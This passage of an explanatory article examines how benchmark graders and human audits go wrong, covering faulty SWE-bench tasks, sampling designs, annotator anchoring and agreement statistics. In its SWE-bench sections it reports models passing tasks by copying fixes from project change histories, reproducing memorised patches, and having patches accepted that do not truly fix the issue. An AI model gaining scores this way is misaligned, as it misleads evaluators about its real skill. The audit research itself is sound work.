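The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. Tests that reject correct patches are concentrated among such tasks, as wrong answer keys were in Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody re-reviewed the other 362 tasks. Even if all of them were sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be faulty. The true share could be higher, because o3 could have passed some narrow tests by happening to make the same choices as the developers. Even the minimum of 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for flawed tasks of all kinds.

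In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. Two model judges read each issue alongside its tests, and a task counted as faulty if both judges thought that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On held-out tasks whose status was known from human audits and earlier results, the pair flagged 89% of those with unfair tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. Correcting for their error rates with the formula for measured accuracy leaves that figure almost unchanged. However, the known tasks were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

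One flagged task asks for a date-entry widget in Django, a web framework, to stop crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't say what it should return. A patch fails if it returns the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates.

To see how much such tests lower scores, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, then re-graded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best leaderboard entries. This time, 61% passed. Counting them all as correct would add up to 12 percentage points to an entry's score, but this is an upper bound because looser tests also pass bad patches. When they required the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks also passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches they inspected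 had fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. This newer benchmark has 731 public tasks, which often require changes to several files, and it adds written requirements to each issue. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation.

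An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers examined each suspect task and formed their own view before seeing the pipeline's analysis. They marked 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so any broken tasks among them would add to both counts.

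OpenAI also renamed its categories, calling narrow tests "overly strict tests" and attributing wide tests to prompts that omit something the tests require. A third category covers prompts that mislead the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an example in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

A model can pass a task that the engineers marked as broken. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unmarked, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault was low coverage, meaning that the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault. It could have guessed what the tests required, or already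 known or found the original fix. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

The benchmark's makers have since revised it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark, but in 223 of them the team changed only files such as the scripts that run the tests, and in 15 the rewording fixed no defect. In 156 tasks (21%), the main fault was tests that required something unstated or contradicted the instructions.

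Where the instructions were at fault, Dan and colleagues rewrote them and left the tests alone. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a patch from the new text, and the team kept the edit only if that patch passed. One task asked models to list the applications installed on a Mac. No model in the team's earlier runs had passed, because they reported "Sample.app" and the test required "Sample". Once the instructions said to drop ".app", all five systems the team tried succeeded. The best system now passes 99.4% of the revised benchmark, failing four tasks. Some of the improvement over earlier scores comes from newer models and the removal of 89 tasks, not from the test repairs.

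### Wrong patches that pass

Reviewers have to check passes as well as failures to find bad patches that pass. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted pipeline flagged it as the main fault in 4.1%. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests. One requires a cache, a store that keeps data ready for reuse. Its tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

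Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for such cases among patches that three coding tools had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a model write new tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the fix. Because a difference is not always a mistake, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect, which inflates the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

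One of the wrong patches was for another SymPy bug. When a certain option was off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the point had none. The patch skipped the check whenever the option was off. SymPy then accepts the ordinary point, but it also accepts a point that does have an imaginary coordinate, which it should reject.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a higher figure by generating stricter tests, some of them designed to catch deliberately faulty patches that the old tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

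Some of those rejections are debatable. In one task, the developers' code must pass a database password to another program in a new way. The original tests use only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they don't convert other values, such as whole numbers, to text. All 25 failed when Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password. The developers' fix includes the conversion, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords. An engineer applying OpenAI's criteria could therefore call the new test wide.

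Tougher tests lower the top 30 scores by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise scores by a median of nine points. Both figures are probably too large because a model decided which requirements the issue implies, and people disagree on that question.

A model may also pass a faulty test because it saw the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, even though the task does not explicitly require it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also had another model probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material, and all three reproduced details of some original fixes, in places word for word.

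A memorized patch can be entirely correct, and passing it is then not a grading error. The score still misrepresents the model's skill, and anyone who audits only failures will miss the faulty test that the patch passed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

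### Would the maintainers accept it?

Tests check how code behaves, but the maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has compared the two standards twice.

The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge into the project as it stood. Of the four that passed, one had a fault in its main functionality, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, about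 a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks.

For the second comparison, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 points below the test scores, compared with a raw gap of 35 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

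The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as unduly harsh on models' patches as on human ones. They may also have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects, which would raise the 68% and make the adjusted gap too wide. Maintainers rejected some patches because the fix did not work or broke other code, and others only for their style. A clumsy patch that does everything the issue asks is correct by the benchmark's standard, so the gap is not a false acceptance rate. The models also had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments.

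METR found few errors in the other direction. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 59.4%, because the reviewers were answering different questions. OpenAI's engineers looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing and judged whether the tests could reject a correct patch. METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good enough to merge, a standard that a working patch with clumsy code would not meet. METR's sample was also small and not random, and even a random sample of 27 tasks with one such case would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

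## Choosing the sample and organising the human judgement

The result of a human check depends on which outputs people judge and how they judge them, as the OpenAI and METR reviews of SWE-bench Verified show.

### Four ways to draw the sample

The simplest audit sample is a random draw from all of a model's outputs. Researchers can also take only the outputs that the grader rejected, or only the cases where models or model judges disagree with the gold label. Alternatively, they can split the outputs into groups (strata) by the grader's mark, sample from each group, and weight the results by group size.

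| Sample | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | True accuracy and both error rates | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Rejected outputs only | The share of rejections that are mistaken | Every false acceptance |
| Disputed cases only | How often a dispute points to a real fault | Faults that no model disputes, and so the overall rate |
| Strata by the grader's mark, reweighted | True accuracy and both error rates | Rare kinds of error within a stratum |

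A random sample is easy to interpret because its proportions estimate those of the whole set directly. But if a grader accepts 95% of outputs, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten rejected ones, too few to estimate how often rejections are mistaken.

Most of the exam and coding audits described above concentrated on rejected outputs, or on tasks that a strong model kept failing. This approach finds false rejections and repairs a benchmark with little effort, but it misses false acceptances, so the corrected score is only an upper limit on the true score.

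Faults are even more common among disputed cases. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had 21 models answer 380 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering. Experts then reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right, shuffled into one list so that they didn't know which were which. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hardest questions and five of the easiest, and the team left those 21 out of the scores.

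Poor results across many models were therefore a good guide to faulty questions. The fault rate for the whole exam is unknown, because nobody re-reviewed the other 340 questions after the models had answered them. If those are faulty as often as the easiest 20 were, another 85 need changes. Withholding mostly hard questions also raises scores. The best model got 90% of the remaining 359 questions right, or about 323. It also got five of the 21 withheld questions right. If it got the other 16 wrong, its score on the full exam would be 328 out of 380, or 86%, so withholding those questions could account for up to four points of its score.

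Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, used a stratified sample to check a model judge, GPT-5 mini, that had graded answers to questions about images. From each of seven data sets, they drew 25 answers that the judge had accepted and 25 that it had rejected, which gave both kinds of error an equal chance to appear. Such a sample over-represents whichever verdict is rarer, so its raw percentages must be weighted to describe the benchmark.

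### A worked example

Suppose a grader accepts 700 of a model's 1,000 outputs, so the measured accuracy is 70%. People re-judge a random 100 of the 300 rejected outputs and find 40 correct. At that rate, the grader wrongly rejected 120 outputs, and the model's accuracy seems to be 82%.

The same people then re-judge a random 100 of the 700 accepted outputs and find ten wrong. At that rate, 70 of the accepted outputs are wrong, so the model got 630 + 120 = 750 right, or 75%. Re-judging only the rejected outputs would have raised the score by 12 points to 82%, which is seven points too high.

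In general, let W_A and W_R be the shares of all outputs that the grader accepts and rejects, and let q_A and q_R be the shares of the two samples that people judge correct. The estimate of true accuracy is

p̂ = W_A·q_A + W_R·q_R = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

Without the weights, 130 correct outputs out of 200 would give 65%, which is lower than the grader's own figure.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. With n_A and n_R outputs in the two samples, it is

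√(W_A²·q_A(1 − q_A)/n_A + W_R²·q_R(1 − q_R)/n_R) = √(0.49 × 0.09/100 + 0.09 × 0.24/100) ≈ 0.026

That is 2.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about two standard errors either way runs from 70% to 80%. A random sample of 200 outputs, analysed without the grader's marks, has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or 3.1 points. It would take about 285 random outputs to match the stratified 200. (These formulas treat the 1,000 outputs as a sample from many possible ones. If only these 1,000 matter, the two errors fall to about 2.3 and 2.7 points.)

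The gain comes from the grader's marks, which already separate mostly right outputs from mostly wrong ones. A random sample weighted afterwards by the same 70:30 split would do about as well here. Stratified sampling helps more when one mark is rare, because it guarantees enough cases of each.

The two samples also give the error rates in the formula for measured accuracy. The grader rejected 120 of 750 correct outputs, so r is 16%, and it accepted 70 of 250 wrong ones, so a is 28%.

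### What a small sample can support

If people agree with a grader on 90 of 100 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate of agreement could easily be several points higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this for a proportion p̂ from n cases, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 out of 100 it runs from about 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000 it runs from 88% to 92%, so ten times the work makes the interval about a third as wide.

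The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when people find no errors. It then gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the grader never errs. The Wilson interval for 25 out of 25 runs from 87% to 100%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no disagreement between the judge and the human annotator on four of their seven data sets. With 25 cases per mark, up to 13% of the judge's acceptances or rejections on any of those four data sets could still be mistaken.

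High agreement can also leave a score very uncertain. On MME-Finance, a set of questions about financial charts, the annotator agreed with the judge on 46 of 49 answers (93.9%). In all three disagreements, the judge had rejected an answer that the annotator accepted, so 3 of the 25 sampled rejections (12%) were mistaken by the annotator's standard. The judge had rejected about 60% of the five models' answers. If 12% of all those rejections were mistaken, the models' average score would rise from 39% to 47%. But three cases are too few to rely on. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 25 is 4% to 30%, which puts the average score anywhere from 42% to 58%, even if every acceptance was right.

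### Why one audit does not cover another model

All six disagreements in that audit came from three of the seven data sets. If the team had checked the judge only on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, they would have found no errors. Overall, the judge was too strict three times and too lenient three times, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that it does not systematically lean either way. Within each data set, though, the disagreements all went in one direction. The judge was too strict on the financial charts and too lenient on ten-option exam questions and open-ended dialogue. The numbers are tiny, but opposite errors on different data sets would distort the score for each one while cancelling in the total.

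A grader's error rate also varies between models, as it did for exact match on NQ-Open, because models write short and long answers in different proportions. Suppose a grader rejects 2% of short correct answers and 30% of long ones. If 95% of one model's correct answers are short, the grader rejects 3.4% of that model's correct answers. If only 20% of another model's correct answers are short, it rejects 24.4% of them. Auditing only the first model would make the grader look nearly faultless.

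Results from a stratified sample of one model's outputs don't carry over to another model, even when r and a stay the same. In the worked example, 10% of accepted outputs were wrong. If the same grader scored 1,000 outputs from a weaker model with a true accuracy of 30%, it would accept 252 correct outputs and 196 wrong ones, so 44% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. Researchers who compare models therefore need some human labels for each model and each kind of task.

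### What the human judges decide and see

The instructions should tell annotators whether to judge if an output is equivalent to the gold label or if it is correct. Judging equivalence is quick and tests whether the grader applied its rule properly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues judged equivalence, showing their annotator the image, the question, the stored answer and the model's answer. Judging correctness also tests the gold label, but requires annotators to work out the answer. A team that needs both judgements should record them separately.

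Annotators should not know which model wrote an output or how the grader marked it. Kamalloo and colleagues hid the systems' names from their annotators, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues hid the grader's mark. The sample must also mix accepted and rejected outputs, because people who know they are reviewing only rejections already know the mark. The shuffled list in the BioEVAL audit similarly hid which questions were easy and which were hard.

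An output's style can influence judges even when they don't know who or what produced it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that an output's assertiveness skews how many factual errors people perceive in it. The layout of the form also matters. The paper found that when raters first checked outputs against a list of specific errors, their overall quality scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who had not seen the list. Giving judges the source document, the image or a search engine lets them check a claim instead of relying on its tone.

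Marking an answer "right" should also take as much effort as marking it "wrong". In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they called a figure wrong, and they flagged fewer errors than the others. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the fuller statistical model). Such a form can still harm an audit, because judges miss more of the wrongly accepted answers, even though they reject fewer correct ones. If judges must give a reason for "wrong", they should also give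 one for "right".

Annotators cannot reach a clear verdict on some outputs. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' annotator left two of 350 undecided, both with long stored answers, and the team excluded them. Excluding two hardly matters, but unclear outputs are usually the difficult ones, so excluding many would make the grader look better than it is.

A single annotator provides no measure of human reliability. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not call their six disagreements errors by the judge. Like several of the studies above, *TeachPro* (2026), a project on student reviews of professors, had two people judge independently and a third settle their disagreements. Suppose each person gets 10% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong, independently of the others. The first two are both wrong 1% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. The third person settles a tenth of those disagreements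 wrongly, so the final label is wrong 2.8% of the time. This method requires an average of 2.18 judgements per output, while a majority vote of three people requires three and has the same error rate.

Having all three people judge every output shows more fully how consistent they are. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) did this in *SciIntBench* for 1,000 responses to requests for help with research misconduct. Their annotators' pairwise kappas ranged from 0.852 to 0.894, and the two model judges' kappas with the human consensus, 0.857 and 0.868, were within that range.

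Adjudication works only to the extent that judges make different mistakes. If two judges share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and the item won't go to a third judge.

### Anchoring on a suggested answer

Showing every judge the same model suggestion can lead them all to make the same mistake. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowd workers. The workers' main task was to tag 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York with themes such as reasons for getting vaccinated. A tag counted if at least three of five workers chose it. One group worked unaided, and other groups saw tags suggested by a model.

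GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unaided workers' tags and 0.79 when measured against tags from workers who had seen its suggestions. The open model Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

Agreement among the workers rose as well. All five workers agreed in applying 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, and 38% when the interface highlighted those tags in advance. High agreement between annotators is weak evidence of quality if they all saw the same suggestion. With the highlighting, the workers also reported more confidence in their answers, but they were no faster.

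The unaided tags were also imperfect. People often disagreed about which themes applied, and some suggestions may have reminded workers of a theme they had overlooked. But GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 without any change in its outputs, so labels made with its help cannot serve as an independent test of it.

Experts can also be swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy assigned topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each labelled one transcript without help and another with GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's precision was 44.0% against the unaided labels and 71.4% against the aided ones. The experts worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. The study used only four transcripts, so the size of the effect on precision is uncertain. Precision rose from 31.4% to 84.9% on one transcript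 but only from 68.4% to 71.1% on another.

These tasks left a lot of room for interpretation, and anchoring may be weaker on factual questions. The risk of anchoring still casts some doubt on the physics audit, whose reviewers saw an AI's preliminary review of each question. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro more safely formed their own view before they read the automated analysis.

That order also keeps the benefit of a model's help. *EduPanel* (2026), which tests a model judge on teaching videos, describes 16 ratings where the final reference differed from the experts' blind average and was closer to the judge's rating. The paper suggests that the judge had detected problems the experts missed. If the experts had seen the judge's evidence before the final reference was set, anchoring could also explain the difference. Recording a verdict both before and after people see the evidence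 lets researchers examine each change.

### Does the gold label bias people too?

The evidence on gold labels comes mostly from machine translation, and it is contested. Judges who cannot read the source language compare a machine's translation with a human one, called the reference. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation*, concluded that the reference strongly biases these judges. In their experiment, 25 people rated the same 100 translations from Chinese. Five saw the source text, and the other 20 were split into four groups, each shown a different reference. Pairs of judges agreed more when they had the same reference (average kappa 0.197) than when they had different ones (0.163).

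Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, re-analysed the data and found mistakes in how the earlier study had calculated its confidence intervals. The corrected intervals overlapped. Average ratings from people who had seen the same reference differed by as much as 0.97 points on the five-point scale, more than the 0.76-point difference between groups with different references. Ma and colleagues found no significant bias in a new crowd experiment either.

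This refutes the claim that the 2016 data demonstrate a strong bias, but the judges agreed so little that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. *REBEAL* (2026) still counts references as a source of bias. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that a second human translation, entered as a competitor to the machines, could be marked down simply for differing from the reference. A correct output could likewise be marked down for contradicting a faulty gold label. When the aim is to test the label, judges should reach their own answer before they see it.

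### Crowd workers and experts

Beck and colleagues could compare crowd workers with experts because experts had already determined the correct figure for every table. How well the crowd workers did depended on what they had to do to spot an error.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of cases the crowd caught |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
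| Violation of the rules for which figures count | 31% |

Crowd workers could see the rules at the bottom of every screen. On another table, the suggested figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of answers were correct. A majority vote would make such results worse, since most people were wrong. Crowd workers can reasonably check whether two answers match, but they are a poor choice when the verdict depends on specialist definitions.

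A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but people who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors than those who liked it. All participants saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors they would have made without them.

Experts differ in accuracy even after training. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) describes a study of 1,324 trained evaluators who each rated four ten-minute classroom videos. Their accuracy was high overall but varied considerably between individuals. A small audit usually relies on two or three people, so it cannot assume they will be as accurate as the average trained evaluator.

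### When the experts disagree

When careful people disagree, their labels can't be treated as the truth, and correcting a benchmark with them may only replace one set of errors with another. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) examined expert ratings of classroom teaching, which have very low reliability. Small models trained to imitate the ratings achieved "super-human" results on standard measures, but methods that allow for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations, and racial biases in both the models and the human raters.

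Suppose two experts' ratings of a set of lessons have a correlation of 0.4 and their errors are independent. Each expert's ratings then have a correlation of √0.4, or 0.63, with the true quality of the lessons. The standard measure of a model is its correlation with a single expert's ratings. If that is 0.5, the model's correlation with true quality would be 0.5/0.63, or 0.79, which is higher than either expert's. But the standard measure could also be 0.5 if the model had learned a bias that the experts share, and part of that 0.5 would then come from reproducing their errors.

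Hardy's results are a strong argument against treating any single rating as a gold label. They are a weaker argument against checks of short factual answers, where raters in the studies above often agreed about 90% of the time. Hardy does not recommend abandoning human ratings or models. On some tasks the small models could cut human costs by 80% and reduce bias, while using GPT's ratings would make the results worse.

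Collecting several labels per item reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias that all the raters share. The blind experts in *EduPanel* had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If that is the reliability of one expert, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.65 for the mean of three experts, and it takes seven to reach 0.8. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) reports majority votes of three or more raters on an AI tutor's replies, but alpha was only 0.359, so those majorities are less certain than they look.

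Some disagreement is not error. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that treats differing labels as information about the question, such as what different groups consider hate speech. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, faced a similar difficulty with open questions on classical Islamic scholarship, where several answers may be legitimate. They had experts write questions from named source works and set limits on the expected answer. This makes grading more stable but narrows what the benchmark tests.

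Written reasons help to show what is wrong with a question. In the BioEVAL audit, nearly all the models failed certain questions, and reviewers attributed many of these failures to ambiguous wording, unclear phrases such as "least important", or a second defensible answer. A vote to revise a question, without a reason, would not have distinguished these problems from a wrong answer key, which needs a different repair.

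Where disagreement remains, researchers can report a range. In the worked example, suppose five of the 90 accepted outputs that people judged correct, and ten of the 40 rejected ones, were unclear. Counting them all as correct gives an accuracy of 75%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 68.5%. The gap of 6.5 points is more than twice the standard error, and judging more outputs would not close it.

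## Measuring whether a grader agrees with people

After people judge an audit sample, each output has one mark from the grader and one from a person. Researchers usually report raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the two marks match. Raw agreement can be high even for a grader that never catches a wrong answer, and it only weakly indicates whether the grader ranks models correctly.

### Four counts

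*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests the memory of AI agents with questions about long logs of their actions. The judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, receives the question, the gold label and the answer being graded, and outputs "yes" or "no". To check the judge, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers by GPT-5.2, and a third settled any disagreements.

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
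|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| **Judge: wrong** | 15 | 88 | 103 |
| **Total** | 205 | 95 | 300 |

Raw agreement is 278/300, or 92.7%. Sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts (1 − r), is 190/205, also 92.7%. Specificity, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects (1 − a), is 88/95, or 92.6%. The three figures are close by coincidence.

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of "correct" marks but assigned them at random:

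κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

The judge accepted 197 of the 300 answers and people accepted 205. By chance, both would accept an answer with probability 197/300 × 205/300, and both would reject it with probability 103/300 × 95/300. These add up to 0.5574. Observed agreement is 0.9267, so kappa is (0.9267 − 0.5574)/(1 − 0.5574), or 0.83. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It also handles missing ratings, graded scales and any number of raters.

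Sensitivity and specificity are the most useful of these figures for interpreting a score because the formula for measured accuracy uses them directly. Zhao and colleagues' memory system scored 57.2%, and another system, Mem1, scored 12.3%. If the judge's measured error rates applied to both systems, their true accuracies would be about 58% and 6%, so false acceptances would account for more than half of Mem1's score. But people checked only GPT-5.2's answers, and the judge may err at different rates on other systems.

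### When nearly every output gets the same mark

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models write code that predicts the right quantity, such as a child's risk of harm if the authorities do not intervene. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response described its own code accurately. It agreed with one author on 102 of 105 responses from newer models (97%). It called all 105 descriptions accurate, so it missed all three that the author found inaccurate.

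A judge that always answers "accurate" will match the author on 102 of 105 responses by chance alone, so p_o equals p_e and kappa is zero. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, the same as for any judge whose marks are unrelated to the truth.

Zhang and Coston attributed the low kappas in their validation to unbalanced labels and kept the judge. They are right that a kappa of zero is weak evidence, because it depends on only three responses. The judge caught none of the three errors, but the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0% to 56%, so it might catch half of such errors in a larger sample. The 97% agreement is just as uninformative, since giving every response the majority label would have produced the same figure.

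They also collected 45 responses chosen to be hard to score. Agreement on the same question was slightly lower, at 43 of 45, but kappa rose to 0.646. These figures imply that the judge and the author both flagged two responses and that one of them flagged two more. The precision of such a check depends mainly on how many examples of the rare label it contains.

The missed cases could affect one of the study's results. Zhang and Coston count a response as misleading if it claims to estimate the right quantity but its code does something else or is described inaccurately. When the prompt explained the setting, they found two misleading responses among 1,350 from the newer models. The author had found inaccurate descriptions in about 3% of the validation sample. If some of those responses also claimed to estimate the right quantity, the true rate of misleading responses could be several times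 higher.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when most items have the same label. For the judge that agreed with people on 102 out of 105 items, AC1 would be 0.97, even though it caught none of the errors. Publishing the four counts avoids this problem because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### Balancing the sample changes kappa

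Sampling equal numbers of a judge's acceptances and rejections, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did, changes kappa, sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a judge accepts 950 of 1,000 outputs, and people would overturn 10% of its acceptances and 10% of its rejections. In a balanced sample, sensitivity and specificity would both be 90%, and kappa would be 0.80. Across all 1,000 outputs, sensitivity would be 99%, specificity 32% and kappa 0.43.

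| | Equal numbers of acceptances and rejections | All 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 32% |

Among all 1,000 outputs, the judge rejected only 45 of the 140 wrong answers. The balanced sample overstates this share because half of its outputs are rejections, compared with only 5% of the benchmark. Weighting the accepted and rejected outputs by the size of each group in the benchmark, as in the earlier estimate of accuracy, corrects these measures too.

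Khanmohammadi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.966 from their balanced sample. Their judge accepted about 64% of all the answers, so its verdicts were already fairly close to balanced. Weighting the pooled results by that share gives a kappa of about 0.96.

### Graded scores

When a judge gives scores from 1 to 5, researchers usually report the correlation between its scores and human scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. A judge that gives 3, 4 and 5 where people give 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect correlation by either measure, even though every score is two points too high. The average difference between the scores is therefore also worth reporting.

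In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots give different advice depending on the user's name. Model judges scored the answers for technicality and helpfulness. Three people, drawn from a group of five, rated each of 198 answers from one chatbot. The Spearman correlation between the judge's score and the average human score was 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness.

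Both figures were higher than the agreement between individual annotators, but this does not mean that the judges were better than people. As Abeliuk and colleagues explain, averaging three ratings removes some of the noise, so the judges were compared with a steadier target than the individual annotators were. A fair comparison would also measure each person against the average of the others.

*BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for writing legal briefs, instead had raters assess the quality of both the experts' scores and the judge's. It reports an average rating of 4.6 for the judge's scores on argument summaries, compared with 2.4 to 4.2 for the experts'. This method can show that a score is reasonable even when it differs from an expert's. But the judge also wrote a justification for each score, and if the raters saw these, a persuasive one could have made a doubtful score look better.

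### Single outputs and rankings

A leaderboard's users mostly care about which model is better, so a grader also needs to rank models as people would. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing every pair of models. If C pairs are in the same order under both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, with no ties, then

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Here are three models, scored by people and by two imaginary graders. Grader X wrongly rejects 6% of the first model's outputs and 3% of the second's, and makes no other mistakes. Grader Y mismarks a random 30% of each model's outputs.

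| | People | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 74% | 62.0% |
| Model 2 | 78% | 75% | 61.2% |
| Model 3 | 76% | 76% | 60.4% |
| Agreement with people on single outputs | | 97% | 70% |
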